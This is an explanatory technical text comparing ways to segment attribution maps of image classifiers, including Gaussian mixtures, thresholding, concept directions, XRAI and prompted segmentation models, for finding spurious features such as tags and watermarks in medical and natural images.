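Splitting a region into several components matters less in Farinhas and colleagues' method, because they add the components together to form one attention map. They show an image with a single region of interest whose shape was too complex for one Gaussian to cover well, and several components covered it better. In PPEPS-WGM, each of those components would be a separate segment and would be judged separately.

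The opposite error occurs when there are more features than components. In an example from Farinhas and colleagues, a network had to count the zebras facing left in a photograph. With three components, the ellipses lined up with the zebras. With two, one peak of the density fell between two animals, and with four, the extra component lay on the ground. If a tag is close to the joint, a component could similarly fall between them and put spurious and core evidence in the same segment.

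### Starting values and the limits of the mixing weights

EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it may stop at a local maximum. In the five-pixel example, suppose both components start with the same mean and standard deviation, and with mixing weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Every pixel then has responsibilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The updates move both means to 0.43, the average position of the attribution, and give both components a standard deviation of about 0.35, after which further rounds change nothing.

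The failure is visible in the segments but not in the mixing weights, which are the same as in the good solution. The first component has the higher responsibility at every pixel, so its segment contains all five, and the second component's segment is empty despite its mixing weight of 0.4.

This is an extreme case of a difference that exists whenever components overlap. The mixing weights divide a pixel's attribution among the components, but the final assignment gives the whole pixel to one of them. For example, a pixel with 10% of the attribution and responsibilities of 0.6 and 0.4 adds 6 percentage points to one mixing weight and 4 to the other, but the first segment receives the full 10%. Summing the pᵢ of a segment's pixels after the assignment is a safer way to report what it contains. Summing their signed attributions is better still, because the noise then cancels.

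To avoid a poor solution, researchers usually run EM from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Farinhas and colleagues used three starting points for each number of components. In the example, the log-likelihood per unit of attribution is 0.90 for the good solution and −0.36 for the stuck one, so choosing by likelihood would select the good one. Koebler and colleagues don't report how they chose their starting values. Someone repeating their procedure could compare the segments from several runs, since a segment that appears in only one run is weak grounds for a correction.

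However, the highest likelihood doesn't always mean a good fit. *Marginal likelihoods of distances and extinctions to stars* (2014) points out that with as many Gaussians as data points, each Gaussian can sit on one point and shrink, so the likelihood has no upper limit. This can happen even if only one component shrinks, as long as the others cover the rest of the data. In the five-pixel example, a third component could sit on the pixel at 0.1 alone, and its density there would rise without bound as its standard deviation fell towards zero. Mixture-fitting software commonly prevents this by adding a small constant to the covariances. For an image, a sensible minimum width would be about one pixel, since the attribution map has no finer detail.

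### Choosing the number of components

Koebler and colleagues used three components for DecoyMNIST and seven for both medical datasets. Three are enough for a small picture of one digit and one grey square. For the knee X-rays they compared four values of J by verdict accuracy, the share of segments overlapping a tag that the judge, an LVLM in their procedure, does label spurious:

| Number of components | Verdict accuracy |
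|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.86 |

Koebler and colleagues conclude that J is not a critical setting as long as it is reasonably large. The figures support this for J between five and nine, but the measure is narrow. It leaves out every segment that doesn't touch a tag, so a judge that labelled all segments spurious would score 1.00 for any J. It also doesn't account for how much of the joint lies in a segment with the tag. The judge was instructed to keep a mixed segment if it covered a large part of the knee, so some of the errors at J = 3 may have occurred because the judge followed its instructions on a segment that was too big. The comparison also covers only the judge's verdicts. Worst-group accuracy after retraining, for each value of J, would be a more direct test.

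The evidence for the skin images is visual. In Koebler and colleagues' example, two of the three segments at J = 3 each cover large parts of both the bandage and the lesion. At J = 7, one segment concentrates on the lesion, and J = 9 is not clearly better. They warn that too many components split features into fragments that are harder for the LVLM to judge.

A fixed J also gives every image the same number of segments. A tagged knee and an untagged one both get seven, even if the attribution lies in only two places. Farinhas and colleagues instead choose the number for each image. They fit mixtures with one to four components and keep the one that minimises the penalised likelihood criterion −2L + λJ, where λ is now the penalty for each component. With λ = 5, they got one component in 80.8% of cases, two in 12.4%, three in 4.4% and four in 2.4%. The resulting attention maps diverged less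 from maps of where people looked for the answer than single-Gaussian maps did (0.54 compared with 0.59). The answers were about as accurate.

The penalty is hard to set. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard choice, multiplies the number of free parameters by the logarithm of the number of data points, but an attribution map has no natural number of data points. A two-dimensional component adds six parameters: two for the mean, three for the covariance and one for the mixing weight. If the software counted all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image as data points, the penalty for an extra component would be about 65. The weights wᵢ in PPEPS-WGM also add up to 50,176, so an improvement of only 0.00065 in the log-likelihood per unit of attribution would outweigh that penalty. Selection by BIC would therefore keep adding components to fit ever finer detail, including noise. Enlarging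 the image would make extra components even easier to justify without adding any evidence.

For this reason, Farinhas and colleagues don't use the number of points. They set λ by cross-validation, on weights that add up to 1. Their λ of 5 requires the log-likelihood to improve by 2.5 per unit, nearly 4,000 times as much as BIC would. This would be too strict for the five-pixel example, where the second component improves it by only 1.26 per unit, so the criterion would merge the two groups into a single Gaussian centred at 0.43. Since λ was tuned for attention maps, using this criterion with PPEPS-WGM would require retuning λ, preferably on images with known spurious features.

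Another approach is to start with too many components and remove some during the fit. Gebru and colleagues do this, using a criterion based on message length to decide when to stop. They point out that conventional criteria find the number of Gaussians that best approximates the density, which may differ from the number of clusters in the data. The ring around the mole is an example, because the best approximation uses several Gaussians for one feature. *Unsupervised object discovery for instance recognition* (2017) works directly on a map of visually prominent areas. It starts with a small region at every position, and the algorithm determines how many remain. On a photograph of a tower, it found four regions on the building and six on background objects. The user doesn't have to choose J or a starting point, but must choose a scale, which controls how coarse the regions are.

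A simpler option would be to fit seven components and discard any whose mixing weight is below a minimum, say 5%. The published comparisons of PPEPS-WGM don't include this cut-off or the other ways of choosing J. The cut-off may keep the wrong components, because clipped noise can give a large mixing weight to a component over irrelevant background while a small tag falls below the minimum. Applying the cut-off to the signed total of each segment instead should keep the tag and drop the noise. The pixels of the discarded segments could then form the "no evidence" class that PPEPS-WGM lacks.

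## Cutting the map by threshold or by internal feature

A threshold creates a "no evidence" class without fitting a mixture. The user picks a value T and keeps every pixel whose positive attribution is at least T, and the remaining pixels form the "no evidence" class. A program then divides the kept pixels into connected components, which are groups of touching pixels, and each component is an evidence segment. To find them, the program starts at any kept pixel, adds the kept pixels next to it, then their kept neighbours, and begins a new component when there are none left to add.

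In the five-pixel example above, any T above 0 and up to 0.2 discards the blank pixel in the middle. This leaves two components, with 60% and 40% of the attribution, the same shares as in the mixture. Thresholding does not require choosing the number of segments.

### Choosing the threshold

The simplest rule keeps a fixed percentage of the pixels, such as the strongest 5%, regardless of how much evidence the map contains. In the earlier map, with 40,000 pixels of noise and a much stronger tag of 200 pixels, the strongest 5% are 2,010 pixels. The mask therefore contains the tag and 1,810 pixels of noise, scattered over the image in more than a thousand specks. Keeping 0.5% would isolate the tag almost perfectly, but choosing that figure requires knowing the size of the tag.

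Otsu's method sets the threshold from the values themselves. Balarini and Nesmachnow (2016), in *A C++ Implementation of Otsu's Image Segmentation Method*, explain it for greyscale images, and it works in the same way on an attribution map scaled to 256 levels. A threshold t splits the pixels into a low class and a high class, which hold fractions q₁ and q₂ of the pixels and have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². The best threshold minimises the variance within the classes:

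σ_w²(t) = q₁(t)σ₁²(t) + q₂(t)σ₂²(t)

The total variance of the map doesn't depend on t, and it equals σ_w² plus the variance between the classes. Minimising σ_w² is therefore the same as maximising

σ_b²(t) = q₁(t)q₂(t)[μ₁(t) − μ₂(t)]²

The program tries every threshold and keeps the one with the highest σ_b². On the noisy map, that threshold falls between the noise values and the tag values, so only the tag remains.

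Otsu's method assumes two classes of pixels, but an attribution map may have more. Suppose a map of a skin image has 1,000 pixels, with 20 on the lesion at a value of 10, 80 on a bandage at a value of 2, and 900 at a value of 0. Splitting the lesion from everything else gives σ_b² = 1.90, while splitting the lesion and bandage from the blank skin gives 1.17. The method therefore discards the bandage, even though it holds 44% of the attribution. Running the method again on the discarded pixels would recover the bandage, but the user would need a reason to do this.

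Balarini and Nesmachnow add that very noisy images have a nearly flat histogram with no good threshold, and suggest reducing the noise first. *No Masks Needed* (2025) applied Otsu's method to integrated-gradients maps of medical images and concluded that the maps needed further processing to give accurate masks. It therefore multiplied the attribution map by a map of the network's internal features, which suppresses noise where those features are weak.

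### Thresholds compared with the mixture

Components can have any shape, so attribution along the border of a mole stays in one ring-shaped segment, whereas PPEPS-WGM would divide it into arcs. A tag's segment also excludes the blank film around the tag, so a correction mask made from that segment would cover less of the image.

The disadvantage is that a single object can split into several segments. If the attribution on a letter R is strong on the upright stroke and the leg but weak where they meet, the letter becomes two segments. A ruler may become dozens, one for each marking. Separate regions can also merge, since a thin trail of pixels above T is enough to join the tag to the knee. A Gaussian component is less sensitive to such details because its mean and covariance average over many pixels.

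Smoothing the map before thresholding closes small gaps, and discarding components below a minimum size removes specks. Each step adds a setting. In DecoyMNIST, the minimum size would have to be at most 16 pixels, the area of the grey square.

The choice of T also affects any measurement made with the segment. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a method that masks the image patches resembling a concept, then perturbs them to measure the concept's effect. A mask that is too small leaves much of the concept in place, so the effect looks weaker than it is, while one that is too large changes unrelated content. The threshold is μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores over all images containing the concept. Performance, measured as a correlation, was fairly stable over a wide range of α on both datasets but fell sharply above 1.75. This suggests that T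 need not be exact, although similarity maps may be smoother than pixel attributions. Because the scores are pooled over many images, the mask can also be large in one image and small in another, which a fixed percentage doesn't allow.

Researchers have long thresholded attribution maps, but often for purposes other than finding spurious features. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the size of the gradient at each pixel to find objects. The method learned the object's colours from the strongest 5% of pixels and the background's colours from the weakest 30%. A graph cut, an algorithm that divides an image in two along a low-penalty border, then assigned every pixel to the object or the background, and the method kept only the largest connected component. It needed colour to outline the whole object because the network might respond only to the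 most distinctive part, such as an animal's head.

That extra step doesn't help to find spurious features, because it extends the mask to pixels that the classifier may not depend on, and keeping only the largest component would discard a small tag in the corner. The method worked fairly well for finding objects, given that the network was trained without location labels. Simonyan and colleagues had an error of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with them.

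### Maps for one internal feature

A threshold separates strong evidence from weak, but it can't be used to distinguish a tag from a bone. Another approach is to make a separate map for each feature the network represents internally. Each layer of the network turns the image into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often assume that a feature such as a ruler corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, meaning a particular weighting of them.

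To find the direction for an artefact, an engineer collects images with and without it, records their activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The weights of this classifier form a concept activation vector, h. The artefact score of a new image with activations a is

s = Σₖ hₖaₖ

Pahde and colleagues locate the artefact by explaining this score instead of a class logit. They give each activation the starting relevance

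Rₖ = aₖhₖ

and use layer-wise relevance propagation to carry these values back to the pixels. For example, if three activations are 4, 1 and 3 and the direction is (0.5, −1, 0), the starting values are 2, −1 and 0, which add up to the artefact score of 1. The last activation is large, but it has no weight in the direction and so contributes nothing to the map. Otsu's method then turns the heatmap into a binary mask.

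The same research group had introduced the technique earlier in *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), using it to cut artefacts out of medical images, including the letter L on X-rays of children's hands. The hands in the dataset are all scaled to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand. A network could therefore estimate a child's age from the letter's size instead of the bones.

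An artefact map shows where the network detects the artefact, but showing that the artefact affects the diagnosis requires the class score. The map doesn't depend on which class the artefact favours, so a tag that clipping removes from the map for "arthritic" can still appear in an artefact map of the same knee.

The direction may be inaccurate. Suppose one activation equals the tag signal plus the brightness of the image, and another equals the brightness alone. The best linear classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The second activation contains no information about the tag, yet it adds negative relevance wherever the image is bright. Pahde and colleagues describe an alternative, the Pattern-CAV, which divides the covariance between each activation and the artefact label by the variance of the label. If brightness is unrelated to the tag, this gives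 (1, 0). They consider the Pattern-CAV better for estimating the direction, and the classifier's weights better for predicting whether an image contains the artefact.

### Tests with timestamps and microscope rings

Pahde and colleagues tested the maps on two artefacts they had inserted themselves, so they knew which pixels each one covered. They added a timestamp to 10% of the diseased images in a collection of pictures from inside the digestive tract, and a black ring like the edge of a microscope's view to 20% of the melanoma images in an ISIC dataset.

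They used two measures. The first is the share of the heatmap's total relevance that falls inside the true mask of the artefact. The second is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the computed binary mask and the true mask, divided by the number in at least one. If the true mask has 1,000 pixels and the computed mask has 100, all inside it, the relevance share can be 100% while the IoU is 0.10.

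| Network and layer | Timestamp: relevance inside | Timestamp: IoU | Ring: relevance inside | Ring: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50, block 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, block 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
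| ResNet-50, block 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, block 4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Timestamps were easiest to locate from the middle or later layers, and the ring from the earliest layers, which are closest to the input. This is plausibly because recognising a string of digits takes several stages of processing, while an edge between black and skin can be detected after very few.

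The IoU for the ring is low because the true mask covers the whole artefact, while the heatmaps were concentrated on its border. The border may be all that the networks needed to recognise the artefact, since the area is uniformly black. This could also explain why only about half of the relevance fell inside the mask, since the pixels on both sides of a border contribute to it. A map of the border correctly shows what the network responds to, but it isn't enough for painting over the whole artefact.

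Neither measure has a fixed standard for a good result. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would have a relevance share equal to the mask's share of the area, so 0.5 is impressive for a small timestamp but might mean little for a large ring. IoU depends on the threshold as well as the heatmap. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), which uses both measures on photographs of birds, computes IoU after keeping a fixed percentage of each heatmap. If the true feature covers 1% of the image and the threshold keeps 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.2 even with a perfect ranking of the pixels.

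The user also has to choose a layer, and the best layer for finding images that contain an artefact may be a poor one for locating it. Pahde and colleagues ranked images by their artefact score and measured average precision, which is 1 if every image with the artefact ranks above every image without it. For timestamps in VGG16, layer 4 had the highest average precision (0.85) but the lowest IoU (0.26). Real artefacts such as bandages and rulers usually have no true mask to compare against, so the user has to choose the layer by looking at example heatmaps.

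Pahde and colleagues used a different procedure for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, because they considered the available backward-pass methods unreliable for these networks. They divided each image into small regions of similar colour and estimated how much each region contributed to the artefact score. The image itself then determines where borders can fall, so the results are closer to content segments.

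Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for spurious features without using artefact directions. They remove each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. Their score is the average effect outside the object's bounding box divided by the average inside, and a value above 1 suggests a spurious feature. This score can miss a small feature, such as a tag, because its effect is averaged over all the tokens outside the box. If 50 tokens inside the box have an average effect of 0.01 and one of the 146 outside has an effect of 0.2 while the rest have none, the score is only 0.14. Kang and colleagues therefore also divide the strongest effect outside the box by the strongest inside. If the strongest effect inside is 0.05 in this example, the ratio is 4.

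### Neurons as masks: Salient ImageNet

A single neuron can be used instead of a direction. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used neurons from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. They chose a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because neurons in such networks often respond to features that people can recognise. They used each neuron's activation map, which records how strongly the neuron responds at each position, as a soft mask with values between 0 and 1.

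The network has 2,048 of these neurons, too many for people to check for every class. For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five neurons with the highest products. Five online workers then looked at the five images that activated each neuron most and decided whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, they judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious neuron.

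To label more images without extra work, Singla and Feizi applied each verdict to the 65 images of the class with the highest activations. In a second study, workers compared the five strongest and five weakest of these images, and for 152 of the 160 spurious neurons (95%) most workers said that the heatmaps showed the same feature. This is good evidence that the verdicts hold for new images, but it doesn't show how accurate the outlines are. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the masks may not cover the whole feature. In one example, a heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and Singla and Feizi had to alter the image to increase the neuron's activation before it became clear that the neuron responded to the wires.

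The masks also come from one network. They show where a feature is, so they can help in testing other classifiers, but they don't show which parts of an image those classifiers use. Their resolution is limited too. The final feature map of a ResNet-50 usually has 7 × 7 positions for a 224 × 224 image, so each position covers 32 × 32 pixels, about four times the area of the tag in the earlier knee example.

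Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason to prefer directions to single neurons. In Pahde and colleagues' ranking test on bandages with VGG16, the best neuron in each layer had an average precision between 0.29 and 0.44, while the directions scored at least 0.98. For pacemakers in the last block of a ResNet-50, however, the best neuron scored higher than the direction (0.95 against 0.77).

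Later methods aim for cleaner features. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It produces masks for all its features in a single pass. The paper tested these masks on 2,000 photographs with outlines for 150 categories and scored them over many thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of T. *ConEx* (2026) finds and segments its concepts automatically, then scales each map by a reference activation for the concept instead of by the image's own maximum, which would set the brightest spot to 1 even in a picture that barely shows the concept.

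### Prior knowledge and overlapping features

Thresholding requires only the attribution map and a rule for choosing T. It can therefore reveal a feature that nobody suspected, though someone still has to recognise what each component covers. Artefact directions require labelled examples, so the engineer must at least suspect that the artefact is there. *Probing the Probes* (2025) needs even more annotation, in the form of segmentation masks for the training images. It trains directions so that their activation-times-direction maps match these masks, which ties each direction to the right location.

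Pahde and colleagues reduce the labelling needed by starting with a few examples, which can come from clustering whole attribution maps. They fit a direction, rank the unlabelled images by artefact score, inspect those at the top, correct the labels and fit the direction again. In this way they found images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. Directions are therefore most useful when a threshold or a mixture has already exposed an artefact in a few images and the engineer wants to locate it in thousands.

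Directions also help when features overlap. If a ruler lies across a mole, thresholding puts both in one component, and neither thresholding nor PPEPS-WGM can divide the evidence at a pixel where they overlap. With separate directions for the ruler and the mole, both maps can be high at that pixel. However, this depends on how well the directions separate the features, and Pahde and colleagues warn that networks may entangle a lesion's colour and natural variation in skin tone. A binary mask of the ruler would still cover part of the mole, so using it for correction could discourage the classifier from relying on the lesion.

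Some features can be detected but not outlined. When Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, the directions ranked the altered images almost perfectly, with an average precision of at least 0.97 in every layer they tested. But they did not try to draw a mask, because the brightening affected the whole image.

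## Segmenting the picture first, and how the two approaches compare

The methods described so far derive their segments from a network's attribution map or internal features. A program can instead divide the picture into segments by content first, then total the attribution inside each one. This approach uses attribution only to rank the segments, because their borders come from the picture itself.

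Segmenting first works on the tagged knee X-ray only if the program gives the letter R its own segment. The total attribution over that segment then measures how much the tag raised the "healthy" score, and the segment's border fits the letter better than an ellipse could.

### XRAI

XRAI, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2019, segments the image six times to reduce the risk of relying on a bad segmentation. It uses a graph-based algorithm with a scale setting that controls how large the regions become. XRAI runs this algorithm at scales of 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200, ignoring any region smaller than 20 pixels. Each run covers the whole image, so regions from different runs overlap, and their combined area is about six times that of the image. A letter might be a separate region at a scale of 50 and part of the surrounding film at 1,200.

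XRAI then widens every region by five pixels. Region borders usually follow edges in the picture, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together, so a tight outline would lose some of them. The wider border also takes in some unrelated pixels. For the square tag in the earlier example, about 15.5 pixels across, the region grows to more than two and a half times the tag's area, compared with nearly five times for the Gaussian segment.

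The next step is to compute an attribution map, using integrated gradients with one black and one white baseline. XRAI then builds up a mask M, which starts out empty. For each remaining region s, it calculates the gain

g(s) = (1/|s \ M|) Σᵢ Aᵢ, summing over the pixels i in s \ M

Here Aᵢ is the signed attribution of pixel i, s \ M is the part of region s outside the mask M, and |s \ M| is the number of pixels in it. XRAI adds the region with the highest gain to the mask, recalculates the other gains and repeats until the mask covers the image or no regions remain. It ranks the regions by the order in which they enter the mask.

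Suppose the letter R covers 200 pixels with a total attribution of 4, and the joint covers 5,000 pixels with a total of 10. A coarser region contains the letter and 800 pixels of blank film, which add nothing to the total. The gains are 0.02 for the letter, 0.004 for the coarse region and 0.002 for the joint, so the letter enters the mask first. Only blank film is now left in the coarse region, so its gain drops to 0 and the joint comes next. Dividing by area puts the letter ahead of the joint despite its lower total, which suits small, concentrated features such as tags.

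Kapishnikov and colleagues reported their results with a variant that averages over both the new region and the existing mask, although they note that counting only the new pixels can work better. In the example, averaging over both would add the blank film before the joint, because 4/1,000 is more than 14/5,200.

XRAI's minimum segment size also matters. The grey square in DecoyMNIST has only 16 pixels, so XRAI would discard it even if the segmentation outlined it perfectly. The square could then enter the mask only as part of a larger region.

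In the blurring test described earlier, XRAI scored 0.749 on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.575 for the pixel-level map with the same two baselines. Both use the same underlying attributions, so the difference comes from grouping them into regions. Grad-CAM, which enlarges a coarse map from one of the network's internal layers, scored 0.760, about the same as XRAI. When Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the maps with the true outlines of objects in photographs, XRAI scored 0.836 and Grad-CAM scored 0.742.

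The comparison with object outlines is less relevant to spurious features, because it gives methods higher scores for covering the labelled object. If a classifier recognises huskies partly by the snow behind them, a good map should cover some of the snow. Kapishnikov and colleagues use this example to argue for their blurring test, which restores the picture in stages and so can show that the snow matters as well as the husky.

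XRAI's lead was smaller in a medical test. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared attribution maps with boxes drawn around pneumonia on chest X-rays. XRAI scored 0.519 out of a possible 1, the highest of the attribution methods. A detector trained on the boxes scored 0.596. Averaging the boxes from other patients, without looking at the X-ray being tested, scored 0.465, which was better than every attribution method except XRAI.

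### When the regions hide the shortcut

LIME, a widely used explanation method, relies even more heavily on content segments. It hides random subsets of them, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attributions, so a poor segmentation affects the attribution values as well as their grouping.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested LIME on a classifier of scanned documents. Identification codes on the pages in their dataset are a known shortcut because they can give away the type of document. Quickshift and SLIC, two standard algorithms that group pixels by colour and position, broke up the page layout and often hid the shortcut. Boxes that text-recognition software drew around the writing exposed it.

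The text boxes also gave more reliable explanations. When Telnoff and colleagues repeated LIME on the same image, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with text boxes, 0.79 with SLIC and 0.43 with Quickshift. When they started without the image content and restored the regions in order of importance, the classifier's score recovered much faster with text boxes (0.76, against 0.37 with SLIC and 0.08 with Quickshift).

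Some of the gain in consistency may come from having fewer regions, since a linear model with fewer weights is easier to fit. A plain 4 × 4 grid was even more consistent than the text boxes, at 0.98. Filling the gaps between the boxes with finer and finer grids lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.62. But the plain grid did worse than the text boxes in the restoration test (0.59), so the shape of the regions matters as well as their number.

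One remedy is to let the regions change during the explanation. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions until one region covers the whole image. The merging rule favours pairs with a narrow range of colours, a small area and a short perimeter. The merges form a tree with the whole image at the top and the pixels at the bottom. The method then works down from the top, always splitting the region with the largest total of Shapley values, until it reaches a fixed number of classifier evaluations.

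The method can therefore cut only where the picture allows, and it uses the classifier to choose among those cuts. A tag that has merged with the surrounding film can still separate further down the tree, but reaching it takes more evaluations. The 20 people in a user study preferred these explanations to those from other methods. The study tested how clear the explanations look, so it doesn't show whether they reveal more shortcuts.

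*H-Sets* combines segmentation and attribution more loosely. It takes masks from SAM, starts from the pixel with the highest attribution in a mask, and adds pixels that affect the score jointly with it. The masks only bias the method towards grouping pixels from the same region, and all the attribution values come from the classifier. This may be why the method could still highlight the corner square in DecoyMNIST.

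### Segment Attribution Tables

XRAI ranks regions in each image but doesn't name them, so its output doesn't show when patches in two images are both watermarks. The Segment Attribution Tables of Hinns and Martens solve this by using a segmentation model that takes names as prompts and returns a mask for each named feature it finds.

For each class, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve parts likely to be typical of it, such as "eyes" and "tail" for a chihuahua. They removed anything too abstract to detect, then prompted the segmentation model with the remaining names. They widened the masks by two pixels because these tended to be slightly too small and the attribution was often highest at the edges.

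The table for an image has one row per segment, showing its mean attribution per pixel. Hinns and Martens rank the segments by the absolute value of this mean, with 1 as the highest rank. Averaging first lets noise cancel, and taking the absolute value afterwards keeps segments that count strongly against the class, such as a tag on an arthritic knee, which PPEPS-WGM would clip from the map for "arthritic". The rank doesn't show whether a segment counts for or against the class, so a user has to check the sign of the mean.

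Ranks are easier to combine over many images than raw attributions, whose scale varies. However, not every segment appears in every image. Relative pooling averages a segment's rank over only the images that contain it. Absolute pooling includes all the images and ranks a missing segment just below the last one found. In 100 pictures of chihuahuas, the model found teeth in 26. Relative pooling gave teeth an average rank of 2.65, second only to the eyes. Absolute pooling moved them to ninth place, with an average rank of 7.78.

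Relative pooling is better for rare spurious features, since absolute pooling would place a watermark that appears in a fifth of the images far down the list. However, a relative average may be based on very few images. The claws had a relative rank of 3.00 because the model detected them in only one picture.

Named segments also let researchers compare networks. Hinns and Martens used photographs of activities whose training images mostly share a setting, such as climbing on rock walls and diving under water. They trained one network on these images and another on a mixture that included other settings. For all three activities they examined, the person had more influence on the second, less biased network. But the person was the most influential segment in only one of the six combinations of network and activity, so the second network still relied heavily on the background.

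### The watermark experiment

Hinns and Martens then tested whether the tables could detect a shortcut that the researchers had planted. They took photographs of horses and zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra images. The watermark's text varied, but its colour and size stayed the same. They trained a network for each proportion of watermarked zebras, then made tables for test images that all had a watermark. "Watermark" was one of the twelve names they gave the segmentation model.

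| Zebra training images with a watermark | Mean rank of the watermark among 12 segments |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 |
| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
| 20% | 3.88 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

At 15%, only the eyes ranked higher than the watermark, and from 20% onwards the watermark came first. Accuracy changed much later. It was fairly stable up to 25%, where it still differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks. When every zebra in the training set had a watermark, the difference reached 50 points, because the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

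The network can learn the shortcut without depending on it. When only 15% of zebra images have the watermark, the network also has to learn about eyes and manes, which are usually enough to classify a clean image. An accuracy test reveals the shortcut only when it changes the answer, but attributions can show that it contributed to the score even when the answer stays the same.

The low rank at 0% is also reassuring, since the table did not falsely flag a network that had never been trained on watermarks. The jump between 10% and 15% is less certain. Hinns and Martens describe training one network for each proportion, so some of the jump may come from chance differences between networks.

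The larger limitation is that they already knew what to look for. Someone who thinks to type "watermark" could also paste watermarks onto clean images and compare the predictions. The table is more useful when there are many suspected features to rank at once, or when a realistic edit is hard to make. It can't rank a feature that nobody has named, unless the segmentation model generates its own labels and happens to include that feature.

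The names do make it possible to count a feature wherever it appears in the image, because a table can put all the watermarks in one row. Hinns and Martens point out that clustering whole attribution maps would tend to sort watermarks by corner, producing several groups for one feature.

For cues that people cannot see, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* instead pools attribution over fixed regions, which can come from a grid, the average edges of all the test images or an anatomical atlas. It then compares how the classifier ranks the regions with how two other networks rank them, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. If the classifier ranks the regions much as the sex-predicting network does, it may be using the same cues. The method works best for images that line up, such as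 brain scans. A watermark placed in a random corner would fall in different regions in different images.

### How often the spurious feature gets its own segment

Adebayo and colleagues checked this directly in 2022 while examining ACE, a method that divides images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a background blur to images, ran ACE's segmentation algorithms on them, and counted how often the added feature was separated into its own segment. The algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

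Segmentation fails on stripes because they cross several objects, so a program that segments by object splits them. It fails on blur because blur changes the texture of the background without adding an object to outline. Summing attribution over these segments can't correct the errors, however accurate the attribution is. If three quarters of the tags share a segment with film or bone, low averages for those segments may hide strong effects of the tags.

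The 25% figure predates SAM and the current models that take text prompts. In one of Hinns and Martens' experiments, the prompted model found the watermark in 247 of 250 images. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the images differ and finding a watermark isn't the same as outlining it exactly. But they suggest that a segmentation model does much better when the prompt specifies what to find.

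Prompting also produces errors, so an expert still has to check the masks. The same model found the muzzle in only 27 of the 250 images and the body in 56, although presumably nearly all the animals had visible bodies. Hinns and Martens say the main weaknesses of their tables are wrong labels, missed objects and masks at the wrong level of detail, such as a whole animal instead of its parts.

*Hide and Seek* provides another measure of these errors. It combined SAM with Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, to mask 143 concepts in everyday photographs. The best detector settings gave a mean IoU of 0.67.

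A model may also return a mask for something that isn't there. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) describes tests for this, in which researchers remove or replace an object and check whether the model still segments it. SAM 3, the latest version of SAM, accepts noun phrases directly, so it may have the same problem. If a model marked a patch of blank film as a "letter" on every untagged knee, the average attribution for letters would fall, and the tag would look less important than it is.

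### The comparison on knee X-rays

Koebler and colleagues compared the two approaches by segmenting their knee X-rays with SAM instead of PPEPS-WGM. They measured how well the judge recognised segments containing a tag, and how much the worst-group accuracy rose after they had corrected the classifier:

| Segmentation | Verdict accuracy | Rise in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPEPS-WGM | 0.87 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |
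| SAM | 0.87 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |

The rises are averages over seven random seeds, with standard deviations. The original network had a worst-group accuracy of 0.03, so the corrected networks reached about 0.19 with the evidence segments and 0.14 with the other approach. Both accuracies are low. With 100 test images in each group, they correspond to about 19 and 14 correct answers in the worst group.

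Koebler and colleagues say the difference arises because SAM tends to join the tag and parts of the knee in a single segment. Verdict accuracy doesn't detect this problem because a joined segment overlaps the tag, so the judge is marked correct for labelling it spurious. The correction mask then also covers part of the knee, and retraining discourages the classifier from relying on bones it should use.

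The paper's main text describes verdict accuracy slightly differently, as whether the segments labelled spurious contain part of the tag. Under that description, a joined segment that the judge keeps doesn't count, even though the tag inside it goes uncorrected. Under either description, two segmentation methods can have the same verdict accuracy but produce correction masks of very different quality.

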